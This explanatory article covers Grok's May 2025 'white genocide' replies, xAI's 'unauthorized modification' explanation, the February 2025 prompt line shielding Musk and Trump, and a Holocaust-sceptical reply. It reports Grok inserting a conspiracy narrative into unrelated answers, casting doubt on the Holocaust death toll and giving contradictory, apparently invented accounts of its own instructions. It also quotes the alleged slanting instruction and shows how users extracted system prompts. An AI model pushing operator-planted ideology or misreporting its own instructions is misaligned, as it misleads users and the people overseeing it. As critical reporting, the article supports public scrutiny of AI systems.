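# Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025 and xAI's claim of an unauthorized modification

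## Grok, its instructions and the first unapproved change in February 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the chatbot's instructions and did not name the person who made it. People doubted this explanation, partly because xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had been posting the same claim about South Africa for nearly two years, and because the company had already blamed an unnamed employee for a politically convenient change in February.

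Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers, and Grok appeared that November. In March 2025 he merged the company with X, which he had bought in 2022 when it was still Twitter, so by May the chatbot and the network it posted on had the same owner. (xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and changed its name to SpaceXAI that July and to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.)

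Grok has its own app and website, but most of the trouble in May came through @grok, an automated account on X. Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that users tag @grok under a post with a question such as "is this real?", and the bot answers in public, often in fewer than 450 characters. Anyone who reads the post can therefore see a bad answer, which in a private chat would reach only one person.

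xAI sold Grok as the honest alternative to chatbots that Musk considered "woke". When the third version came out in February 2025 the company called it "maximally truth-seeking", a phrase that CJR's *On Musk, Grok, and the Press* picked out of the launch. The truth as Grok told it often displeased its owner. On immigration and transgender issues many of its answers ran against Musk's views, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It had also called Musk one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X, as Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk's AI turns on him*, reported in November 2024.

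### System prompts and fine-tuning

A company that dislikes its chatbot's answers can change them in two different ways, and most of the argument about Grok is over which one somebody used.

The quick way to change Grok's replies is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that xAI places ahead of every conversation. Each time a user writes to Grok, xAI's software assembles a text with the system prompt at the top and the user's message below, along with any search results. The model continues that text word by word to produce its reply, and everything already in the text can affect the wording. Once someone puts an edited prompt into service, the next conversation starts from it, with no need to retrain the model. One edit can therefore alter replies to a great many users within minutes, and deleting it reverses the change just as fast. Because the prompt precedes every question, a new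 line can also affect replies to questions it has nothing to do with. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

Fine-tuning is slower than editing the system prompt because it takes preparation and computing time. Engineers gather examples of the answers they want, or ratings of answers the model has already given, and use them in a further round of training that adjusts the model's internal numbers until the preferred answers become more likely. This doesn't alter the system prompt, so a user who gets the chatbot to print its instructions won't see the change. Outsiders can compare answers from before and after the training and guess at what changed.

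Both methods can produce operator-driven bias, meaning a slant that the company or its owner puts into the answers rather than one the model picks up from its training data or users. Prompt edits tend to be the cruder method. In Grok 3's first week, when users asked which Americans deserved the death penalty, Grok named Donald Trump and Musk. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI quickly added a line to the prompt to keep Grok off the subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Grok Grok*, called this a band-aid that failed on tiny variations of the question. He thought different training could shift Grok's politics within a reasonable range, but he did not think xAI could feed the model live news and also stop it from picking up what was repeatedly reported about the two men.

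### The "white genocide" claim

Scholars trace the popularity of the phrase "white genocide" to a 1988 manifesto by the neo-Nazi David Lane, and white nationalists have long used it to describe an alleged plot to extinguish white people. The South African version holds that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of a genocide. The television host Tucker Carlson brought this claim to a large American audience. In 2018, one of his Fox News segments prompted President Trump to order an inquiry into South African land seizures.

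The claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa draws on real attacks on farms, which include murder, rape and robbery. Afrikaner lobby groups such as AfriForum report high murder rates. But the victims are of all races, and police data and academic research suggest that the main cause is ordinary crime, with little sign of racial targeting. Genocide means acts meant to destroy a group as such, and a high murder rate does not establish that intent. Czopek found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organized killings of white farmers. The Institute for Security Studies, a research body in Pretoria, has called the claim "completely false". In 2025 a South African court dismissed it as "imagined", in a ruling that Grok mentioned in one of its May replies.

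People who claim that white South Africans face genocide often cite the song "Kill the Boer" as proof of intent. "Boer" is Afrikaans for "farmer" and also refers to Afrikaners, white South Africans descended mainly from Dutch settlers. The song dates from the struggle against apartheid, and Julius Malema, who leads the Economic Freedom Fighters party, still sings it at rallies. Earlier court rulings found it to be hate speech in certain contexts, while a 2022 ruling treated it as protected political expression. The rulings dealt only with speech, and none found that anyone was carrying out a genocide.

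Musk, who was born in Pretoria and left South Africa at 17, took up the subject in July 2023. He wrote to President Cyril Ramaphosa on X that people were "openly pushing for genocide of white people in South Africa" and asked why Ramaphosa said nothing. In February 2024 he posted that the country's likely future leader, meaning Malema, was calling for the genocide of four million whites. He also shared a video of white crosses along a country road and said they marked the graves of murdered farmers. Local people had put up the crosses, which did not mark graves, for a short protest in 2020 after robbers killed a farming couple. The organiser said the crosses stood for farmers of all races.

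By the spring of 2025 Musk also had a business quarrel with South Africa. In March he wrote that Starlink, his satellite internet service, could not operate there "because I'm not black". South African critics answered that Starlink had never submitted a complete licence application. Musk posted about the country more often and more heatedly in May, the month of Grok's replies.

American policy had moved the same way. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that cut off aid to South Africa and offered Afrikaners refugee status, while his administration was barring nearly all other refugees. The first 59 arrived in the United States in the same week that @grok began raising the subject unasked. Many people were therefore posting about white South Africans on X that week, and Musk was among the most vocal.

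### The February 2025 change

xAI had a similar but smaller incident three months earlier. It released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and by 23 February an X user called Wyatt Walls had posted screenshots of its system prompt, which included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"* (Jackson, 2025), a user got Grok to list its instructions simply by asking it to print every one it followed when answering who spread the most disinformation on X.

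This case dates from February 2025, though some accounts mistakenly put it in 2024. The line was in the prompt of a model that xAI released that month, and Czopek dates the company's replies to 23 February. The OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is also from that month. The mistake may come from the story Morris wrote in November 2024, when an earlier Grok was already naming Musk and nobody had yet reported an instruction against it.

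The instruction did not work very well. In an archived conversation cited in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025), Grok said that it lacked the data to name the biggest spreader of disinformation, but it still called Musk "a notable contender" and then revealed the instruction. The reaction was sharp. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported the restriction alongside another user's complaint that the same model had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons. It looked to critics as if xAI was protecting its owner's reputation better than it was protecting the public.

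Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, answered on X within a day. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said that an employee who had come from OpenAI, the rival that makes ChatGPT, had pushed the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He said this person had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and that Musk had not been involved at any point. He also said that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and that he was glad the company kept its prompts open. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he wrote. He added that the employee had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help, and that nobody would lose their job over it.

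Parts of this account have outside support. The screenshots and Babuschkin's admission show that the instruction existed. Jones, writing for Euronews's fact-checking desk, confirmed that it was gone; by early March Grok was answering the question with just "Elon Musk". She also asked Grok whether it had ever received such an instruction. It first denied this and then described the episode as "a blip". Neither answer is good evidence, because a chatbot keeps no record of its past system prompts and can only repeat what it finds in its search results or make something up.

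Babuschkin is the only source for the rest, and he gave two accounts of how the line got through that are hard to reconcile. He said that the employee asked nobody, but also, as Jackson reports, that the code reviewers missed the change. Code review requires a second person to approve a change before it goes live, so if reviewers missed this one, somebody had at least a chance to stop it. According to The Decoder, the line reportedly slipped past review ahead of a larger update, which may reconcile the two accounts. If so, the employee may never have mentioned the edit to anyone, and the reviewers may have approved it along with everything else. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Another X user replied that they could not and that Babuschkin was doing damage control, but neither offered any evidence.

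Mowshowitz gave xAI credit for admitting the change and reversing it quickly, when it could have pretended that nothing had happened. But he rejected the excuse that the employee had not absorbed the company's culture, arguing that if a newcomer could push a new prompt alone, letting newcomers do so was part of the culture. He also repeated a hypothetical from the policy writer Dean Ball, who asked whether anyone would have accepted that a former Google employee had acted alone if users had found a line in an OpenAI prompt forbidding criticism of Sam Altman, its chief executive, or of Joe Biden.

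Mowshowitz suggested two other explanations. Someone at the top may have demanded an immediate fix, or the employee may have guessed what the boss would want and made the change without being asked. He had no inside knowledge, and no public evidence supports the first explanation. The second is close to Babuschkin's account, in which an employee saw people criticising the owner and tried to help. In that case, Babuschkin's denial on Musk's behalf could be true, but requiring review would still do little good if the reviewers were also guessing what Musk wanted.

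Babuschkin's remark that the system was working has some basis. Users could read the prompt, they found the line within days of the launch, and xAI removed it. But the same prompt also included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only meant to stop Grok from reciting its instructions when nobody had asked. Mowshowitz partly accepted that but pointed out that xAI could have told Grok to reveal them only on request. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Babuschkin's post about not protecting the prompts later disappeared from X. No one at xAI is known to have noticed the line before users did, and users found it only because someone happened to ask Grok the right question and it answered.

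That kind of check can reveal only changes to the text of the prompt. In April 2025 The Decoder found that Grok had stopped naming Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X and now called the question hard to settle. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 gave the new answer, even after rewording and follow-up questions, so the outlet inferred that xAI had changed the behaviour on purpose. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one newsroom's tests, and this time there was no visible instruction to confirm it. A reworded prompt, a new search filter or fine-tuning could each have produced the same answers.

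## The replies of 14 May 2025 and what probably caused them

xAI says somebody changed the @grok bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, 14 May 2025. Several outlets credit the first public report to Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at The New York Times. According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's Grok AI is spamming X users*, Toler posted four screenshots and wrote that the bot "can't stop talking about white genocide in South Africa". Hip-Hop Wired's *Elon Musk's Far-Right Tendencies Exposed By His AI Bot* links to a Toler post. X numbers its posts by time, and this post's number corresponds to 10:29 a.m. Pacific, about seven hours after the change if xAI's time is right. Either the bot had been giving these replies all morning and few people noticed, or the change took a while to take effect.

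Other journalists soon saw the same behaviour. In Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’*, a writer describes replying "@grok is this true?" to an old photo of a comedy writer's puppy and getting a paragraph about farm murders. CNBC got the same result from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025). Ars Technica's *xAI’s Grok suddenly can’t stop bringing up “white genocide” in South Africa* (2025) reports that a search of the bot's replies for "genocide" or "Boer" turned up dozens, perhaps hundreds, of off-topic posts.

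The posts were already disappearing by then. The reply about the puppy was gone by 3:45 p.m. Pacific, and by Thursday the bot seemed to be back to normal. Platformer says only that "someone" deleted the posts, while Gizmodo thought it was X. The surviving evidence is mostly screenshots and archived copies, chosen by people who found them funny or alarming. They show that Grok often went off topic, but they can't be used to estimate the share of its replies that did.

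### What the bot wrote

One user asked how many times the American television brand HBO had changed its name. Grok answered that HBO had done so twice since 2020, then started a new paragraph about South Africa. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reproduces that paragraph. Grok wrote that some people cited farm attacks and "Kill the Boer" as evidence of genocide, while courts and experts attributed the attacks to general crime. It added that it was sceptical of both narratives.

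Another user asked Grok to explain a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of Fortnite, a video game in which players build shelters and fight to be the last one standing. Grok did this quite well for several sentences, comparing peace to dropping your weapons and building a base with your squad. The reply then switched to South Africa, without connecting it to the pope or the game, and ended by calling the truth "murky".

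Platformer quotes Wired's account of a user who asked Grok to confirm the salary of Toronto Blue Jays pitcher Max Scherzer. Grok replied with an explanation of the "white genocide" claim that called it "highly debated" and cited AfriForum.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by giving it a photograph she had taken at the Westminster Kennel Club dog show and asking, "is this true?" According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), the reply began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial", and went on to mention farm attacks and the song.

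In most of the replies that reporters quoted, Grok called the claim contested, which is odd if somebody wanted Grok to promote it. These replies were still misleading, because a court had dismissed the claim and Grok presented it as one side of an open debate. A few replies went further. Defector's *Elon Musk’s Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* shows Grok answering a user's despairing question about society by citing "the white genocide in South Africa, which I'm instructed to accept as real". Grok ended even that reply by saying it remained sceptical of any narrative.

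On the same day, a user asked Grok whether anything had changed since March, when it contradicted a post by Musk about "white genocide". Grok answered that no credible evidence supported the claim. Gizmodo also got normal answers to questions about a well-known joke post and a Time magazine article. So the edit did not affect every reply, and it changed the topic of Grok's replies more reliably than their conclusions.

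Grok kept returning to South Africa even when users questioned its replies. *The Grok 'White Genocide' Incident* (Molloy, 2025) recounts that when a user objected to the digression about Scherzer, Grok apologized for having "veered off-topic" and then began again with "Regarding white genocide in South Africa". Another user asked, "you ok?" Grok replied that it was functioning fine and that its recent off-topic answers were "not ideal", then spent two sentences on South Africa before promising to keep to the point.

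### Evidence for a prompt edit

Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer. Chatbot output normally varies, she argued, yet Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever people asked. She thought someone had wanted Grok to give this response in certain cases but made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often.

Her inference is sound, but "hard-coded" may suggest that the software pasted in a fixed paragraph, and the surviving replies do not appear to contain one. The reply about the puppy mentions more than 4,000 farm murders since 1994, and one of Toler's screenshots gives 47 to 49 a year between 2018 and 2020. A reply in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, the *Star Wars* character, mentions 214 attacks a year. One would expect the same arguments with different figures if the model wrote each reply afresh under a common influence, which could have been a prompt or some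 other change to the model.

Two computer scientists interviewed for 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* thought a change to the system prompt most likely caused the replies. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta said that it is hard to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly, but that xAI could force it to by editing the prompt. He argued that a more careful change to the model's internal numbers would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech added that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that conflict with other instructions. He said that if this was a prompt edit, xAI had not tested it enough.

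Riedl did not rule out other causes. Fine-tuning can cause overfitting, in which a model learns a new pattern too strongly and applies it where it does not belong. Overfitting would also produce irrelevant replies, so Guzdial's point about relevance is weaker than his point about speed. The speed argument is not conclusive either, since xAI could have prepared a fine-tuned model over weeks and deployed it that morning.

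Riedl also drew a comparison with a 24-hour demonstration run in 2024 by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, researchers had found a combination of artificial neurons in the model that became active whenever it met a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. They then increased the strength of this pattern. When asked how to spend $10, the altered Claude recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

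Anthropic changed Claude's internal activity directly, after finding the right pattern among millions, and stressed that it had neither added a system prompt nor fine-tuned the model. Somebody at xAI with the same tools could in principle have done this with "white genocide", and Riedl said that such a change could only be deliberate. But Claude worked the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers, while Grok often answered the question properly and then added a separate passage about South Africa, as if completing a second task. Grok also wrote that it had been instructed, which fits a written instruction much better than an amplified pattern.

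### What Grok said about its own instructions

The value of Grok's statements about itself as evidence depends on when and how it made them, though many people took them as a confession. A language model can copy text in its input, so if a user asked about the system prompt while the altered version was in use, Grok could have repeated the real instruction, as it did in February. But a model produces a plausible answer even when it has nothing to copy. A user who asks who told Grok to discuss "white genocide" implies that somebody did, and a model tends to build on the premise of a question.

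The @grok bot could also look up what people were saying about it. Its replies to CNBC on Wednesday cited X users' posts and news reports about its own behaviour as evidence that someone had probably made "a deliberate adjustment". Grok gave Musk's influence as the likely source, based on his public statements. In a reply quoted by VentureBeat, it cited an X user's post for the claim that Musk had reportedly adjusted its answers. Much of this was speculation repeated from X, though readers might take it for inside knowledge.

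By Thursday Grok's explanations contradicted one another. Its reply to CNBC was that it "wasn't programmed" to promote such ideas. Its reply to Fortune, for Nolan and Smith's article, was that xAI had "explicitly directed" it to accept the claim. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) quotes a third explanation, that a fine-tuning update had given the topic too much weight because it was popular on X. Nothing outside Grok's own reply supports this third explanation, although it sounds the most technical. After xAI restored the old prompt, the altered text was no longer available for Grok to copy.

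Grok's unprompted remarks about its instructions deserve more weight, because leading questions can't explain them. Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025) quotes a post in which Grok said it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real", though nobody had asked about its instructions. Grok might have picked the phrase up from other posts, but a simpler explanation is that it was repeating a hidden instruction.

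Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, obtained the most detailed version. On 14 May she posted a screenshot in which Grok gave what it called the verbatim instruction from its system prompt. The text, which Defector reproduces, told Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to treat farm attacks and "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. It also told Grok to acknowledge that the issue was complex, call for more primary data and be sceptical of mainstream accounts that dismissed the claims. Grok was to reflect this view in its answers "even if the query is unrelated", without condoning violence.

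Tufekci was careful not to present the instruction as confirmed. In a post quoted in Neowin's *Altman mocks Musk's Grok AI over its sudden 'white genocide' obsession* (2025), she attributed its existence to Grok ("according to Grok") and said only that it "seems" xAI had added the instruction.

The text matches the replies well and would explain the mention of the song, the hedging and the digressions. But a model that could read the day's replies and complaints could also have written an instruction to fit them. Grok added that the text had been in its prompt before the interactions of 14 May. A system prompt does not ordinarily record when someone edited it, so Grok probably made up that detail and may have made up others.

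Experiments gave some support to the idea that text in Grok's prompt caused the replies. Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025) report in *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* that independent researchers produced similar replies by putting an instruction before their questions to always treat the claims of "white genocide" as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". The experiments show that a short piece of text is enough to cause the behaviour, but they cannot show that xAI's prompt contained those words, and Foulds and colleagues say that the specifics remain unknown.

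### How one missing condition could have done it

Tufekci guessed that whoever wrote the instruction had applied it to queries in general, so it also affected questions about HBO. Two invented instructions, neither of them xAI's text, illustrate the difference between that and an instruction limited to relevant queries.

- **With a limit:** "If the user asks about attacks on farmers in South Africa, treat the claim of 'white genocide' as real and mention 'Kill the Boer'."
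- **Without a limit:** "When you reply, treat the claim of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real and mention 'Kill the Boer'."

Suppose a user asks how many times HBO has changed its name. Under the limited version of the instruction, the condition is not met, so the model should answer "twice since 2020" and stop. Under the unlimited version, that answer doesn't fully follow the instruction, so the model is likely to add a passage about South Africa, as Grok did in its real HBO reply.

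If the user then asks what South Africa has to do with HBO, the unlimited instruction also applies to that reply. The model may apologize, because the complaint is reasonable, and then raise the subject again. A photograph of a dog with the words "is this true?" contains no claim that Grok could check, while the instruction contains a prominent one, which may be why the replies to Golbeck and Gizmodo opened with South Africa. The limited version would still have made Grok give slanted answers about South Africa, but far fewer people would have noticed.

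xAI's statement, which it posted late on Thursday, fits this account. It said that someone had modified "the Grok response bot's prompt on X" and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company had little to gain from inventing such an admission, and Guzdial and Riedl had already pointed to the prompt without its help. A prompt change is therefore established.

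The instruction probably affected more replies than its writer intended. The main evidence against this is the phrase about unrelated queries in Tufekci's text. If the phrase is genuine, the writer asked for the digressions, but if Grok generated it as a false explanation of its behaviour, they were probably an accident. Only the actual wording could settle this, and xAI did not publish it or name the person who wrote it.

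## xAI's explanation and the dispute over it

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer, and then explained itself in a single post on X late on Thursday 15 May, which was already 16 May in some time zones. VentureBeat reproduced the whole text.

xAI wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made" to Grok's prompt early on 14 May, and that directing the bot to give "a specific response on a political topic" violated the company's internal policies and "core values". It did not name the topic, and the post does not contain the words "South Africa" or "white genocide". xAI also said that somebody had "circumvented" its code review for prompts and that it had since conducted "a thorough investigation".

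xAI then made three promises. It would start publishing Grok's system prompts at once on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change. It would add "additional checks and measures" to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock and deal with those that its automated systems missed.

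News reports made this account sound more definite than it was. The New York Times' *Employee’s Change Caused xAI’s Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025) attributed to xAI the claim that an employee had made the change, and CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company. The post contains neither, and mentions employees only in its promise about future checks. The phrase came from Grok, in a joking reply to a user who asked whether xAI had put it in timeout. The natural reading of the post is still that an employee made the change, since xAI aimed its remedy at employees. But Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* took the vague wording as a hint that the owner might have made it.

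xAI left out most of what a reader would need to judge its account. It gave no name and no motive, and it did not publish the altered wording. It did not explain how the person got around review, or say when the company undid the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* and PC Gamer's *Someone flipped a switch on Elon Musk's Grok AI* both noticed that it was also silent about any consequences for the person responsible.

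A company may have good reason not to name an employee to angry users on X, but that hardly explains withholding the text of the instruction. xAI had also said more in February, when Babuschkin gave a motive, mentioned the employee's previous job, said that nobody would be fired and denied that Musk was involved, a denial missing from the May statement.

Nobody seems to have filled these gaps since. In a July 2025 review of Grok's failures, Czopek wrote only that "someone" had made the modification, and as of December 2026 no news organisation is known to have identified that person.

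### If the statement is true

Even if xAI's explanation was true, it gave people reason to worry about the company's controls. xAI said one unapproved edit had changed Grok's public replies to people who tagged it, and this was the second such case in three months. PC Gamer called the explanation basically the same excuse as last time.

Who could have "circumvented" xAI's code review depends on how the company enforced it. A company can rely on staff to follow the review rule, or its software can block any change that a second person has not approved. Even companies that enforce the rule in software often let a few senior engineers override it in an emergency. Many employees could have made the change if xAI relied on staff to follow the rule, but only a few senior engineers could have if it took an emergency override. xAI's promise of "additional checks" would fit either case, so outsiders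 cannot tell from it whether the company fixed the right problem.

xAI was also slow to notice. Its promise about monitoring implies that it already had automated systems looking for bad answers, yet Grok's replies went on for hours, and it was users and journalists who raised the alarm in public. The explanation came more than a day and a half after the edit. Newsday noted that Musk's own complaints about his rivals' lack of transparency had fed the criticism during the wait.

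In xAI's defence, the replies stopped on the day they began, and the company admitted that somebody had tampered with the prompt and announced specific reforms. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called publishing prompts a helpful step. Other companies often change their chatbots without announcing it. Platformer pointed out that an unannounced update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering a month earlier, and that Anthropic's 17,000-word prompt for Claude contained many small patches.

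That defence is fair within limits, but the fix came after public ridicule and may not have been complete. The Register's *Whodunit?* (2025) reported that some users could apparently still set Grok off with a vulgar meme phrase. There was also some reason to doubt that xAI would keep its promises. The same edition of Platformer noted that the company had just missed its own deadline for publishing a finished AI safety framework.

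Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a broader complaint from Devin Kim, a former engineer at the company. Kim alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety while developing Grok, and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leadership. These are one side's claims in an employment dispute, and even if Kim is right about the company's priorities, that would not establish who edited the prompt in May.

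### Operator-driven bias

Other critics worried less about how the edit got past review than about a chatbot's owner being able to make such edits at will. Before xAI's statement, Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on X that Grok's replies seemed like the bugs that follow "a recently applied patch". He hoped he was wrong, because it would be "really bad if widely used AIs got editorialized on the fly" by whoever controlled them.

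Sam Altman reposted Graham's message and added that he was sure xAI would provide "a full and transparent explanation soon". He then jokingly imitated Grok, writing that the matter could only be understood "in the context of white genocide in South Africa" and breaking off as he was about to mention his instructions. Altman runs a competitor and was fighting Musk in court at the time, so his mockery is weak evidence.

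Golbeck, the computer scientist who had tested Grok with her dog-show photograph, told the Associated Press that it was "awfully easy" for those in charge of such systems "to manipulate the version of truth that they're giving". She worried that people wrongly treat chatbots as judges of what is true, which was already a habit on X.

Foulds and colleagues argued that companies can use the methods developed to keep chatbots from causing harm, such as system prompts and training on human ratings, just as easily to spread an ideology. They imagined a slanted chatbot shaping what pupils learn, or nudging vulnerable people towards violence. They wrote that about 3% of employees click on phishing links, and that enormous harm could follow if a slanted chatbot persuaded a similar share of a large platform's users. But nobody had measured how many people such a chatbot persuades. Grok's replies in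 May probably persuaded very few, since they were hedged, irrelevant and widely mocked.

The writer Max Read, quoted in Platformer, saw an advantage in the failure. People may trust an AI that seems to work by magic, but once they know its owner can steer it, they can treat it with the same suspicion as a newspaper or a cable channel. That helps only if they can see the steering, and Platformer expected later attempts to be subtler and more relevant to the question, so people might not notice them.

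Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, compared the episode to the scandal over Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew Black Founding Fathers, Asian Nazi soldiers and a female pope. Users who specifically asked for white founders or male popes still got diverse images, so something in the system was overriding their requests. Google was apparently trying to correct the opposite fault, in which a request for pictures of lawyers returns only men. Musk called the result "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming".

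In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta argued that Grok had imposed its maker's political views on users who had not asked for them, as Musk had accused Google of doing. She also compared the companies' responses. The Google executive in charge of Gemini paused the feature, explained what had gone wrong and apologized, and Musk said that another senior executive spent an hour on the phone with him. When Grok failed, Musk kept posting about South Africa and his character in the video game *Diablo*, and had not acknowledged the episode by the time she wrote.

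Google accepted that its own choices had caused the problem, while xAI said that the change in Grok broke its policy. If xAI's account is true, its leadership did not choose the bias, and the comparison with Google is unfair to xAI. But if the account is false, xAI behaved worse than Google, which had a defensible aim for its overcorrection and admitted responsibility.

DiResta wanted companies to let users see their chatbots' values rather than try to remove them, which she thought impossible. She wanted published prompts with a history of changes, disclosure whenever a company adjusts a model by hand in response to news or an executive's wishes, and records that would let outsiders audit the output. Just as she was about to send her essay, xAI announced that it would publish its prompts. She added that this might be good, or it might be "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it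 embarrassed Musk.

Her second request matters because prompts are only one source of slant. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, Business Insider had seen internal documents in which xAI told the people who label its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". That guidance was official, and nobody could find it by reading the prompts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that when somebody asked xAI for more openness about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

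### Who changed the prompt, and why

xAI's statement leaves room for at least four stories. An employee may have believed in the "white genocide" claim and acted alone, or may have wanted to please Musk. Somebody may have wanted to embarrass him. Or the order may have come from Musk or another senior person.

**An employee may have acted from conviction.** This easily fits xAI's statement. The subject was widely discussed on X that week, and an employee who thought Grok was wrong about South Africa could have decided to correct it. The explanation is a little suspicious because both known cases served Musk's interests or matched his views. If employees with varied opinions were adding unauthorized lines to the prompt, we would expect some of those lines to annoy him. However, two cases are very few, and people who choose to work for Musk may well agree with him.

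One possible explanation is that an employee made the change to please Musk. According to Babuschkin, something similar had happened in February. There was also an obvious occasion for it in May. Gizmodo reported that on the day before the strange replies, Musk had shared a video of roadside crosses with the comment "So many crosses". The original poster had written that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses represented farmers of every race. The Register recalled that in March Grok had described Musk as "just a billionaire amplifying a skewed perspective". Gizmodo thought it entirely possible that workers had seen Grok correct their boss and wanted to bring its answers closer to his views, and The Register also considered such a motive likely. But the only evidence is that there was a plausible occasion, and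 nobody has produced a message or a witness.

**Sabotage.** The Register also suggested a rebel who wanted to draw bad publicity to Musk's views, and VentureBeat mentioned a disgruntled employee. The edit did make Musk and his company look ridiculous, but a clumsy instruction from a sincere believer would have had the same effect. The replies, which mentioned complexity and conflicting evidence, were also strangely cautious for sabotage, since a saboteur could have made Grok say something much worse. If a hostile insider had been responsible, xAI would have had good reason to announce it. It did not, which makes this the weakest of the four explanations, though a company might keep quiet about a saboteur on legal advice.

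Gizmodo made the fullest case that Musk ordered the edit. It argued that he had the motive and had done something similar before. In 2023, after a Super Bowl post by President Biden got 29 million views and his own got 9 million, Musk flew back to Twitter's headquarters and demanded changes to the algorithm. Users soon saw a flood of his posts. The Grok edit was made at 3:15 a.m. in California, but Musk was travelling in the Middle East with President Trump, and it was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar, where his plane landed at around that time. This answers only the objection that he would have been asleep. Gizmodo admitted that it had no proof of his involvement, and none has appeared since.

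Grok's replies about who was responsible are not evidence for either side. When Marlow Stern of *Rolling Stone* asked whether the rogue employee was Musk himself, the bot replied that it doubted it, because the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". The argument is reasonable, since an owner can tell a reviewer to approve what he wants. But an impatient owner might also skip the procedure, and xAI could then call the edit unauthorized in the narrow sense that nobody had reviewed it. Grok had also named Musk's influence as the likely cause on Wednesday, so anyone who treats its defence of Musk as evidence has to count that earlier reply too.

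Of the four explanations, an employee trying to please Musk has the closest precedent, but that precedent depends on Babuschkin's account. The evidence does not rule out an order from above or an employee acting on private conviction. The explanations also overlap, because if a boss complains enough about a chatbot, an employee may change it without being ordered to.

If xAI's account is true, its controls failed, because one person could put a political message into Grok's public replies without anyone's approval. If the account is false and someone senior ordered the edit, management is at fault for the edit and for misleading the public about it. If an employee made the edit by guessing what Musk wanted, both the controls and management are implicated, since the controls failed and Musk's known opinions supplied the motive. The promised checks on employees address only the failure of controls,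 because a reviewer who works for Musk would find it hard to refuse a change he asked for. Publishing the prompts would help with both problems, but only if the slant is in the prompt.

### The Holocaust reply

On 15 May, before xAI had commented on the South Africa replies, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. It wrote that mainstream sources put the figure at around six million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". It added that the scale of the tragedy was undeniable and that it condemned the genocide.

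The primary evidence requested in Grok's reply is abundant. *Musk's AI bot Grok blames its Holocaust scepticism on programming error* (2025) points to Nazi Germany's own reports and records and to demographic studies, which historians used to calculate the number of Holocaust victims. The US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes grossly minimising that number in contradiction to reliable sources.

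On Friday Grok attributed its reply to "a May 14, 2025, programming error, not intentional denial". It wrote that an unauthorized change had made it question mainstream narratives, and that xAI had corrected this by 15 May and blamed a rogue employee. Futurism quotes another reply in which Grok defended the same answer as "nuanced, not skeptical".

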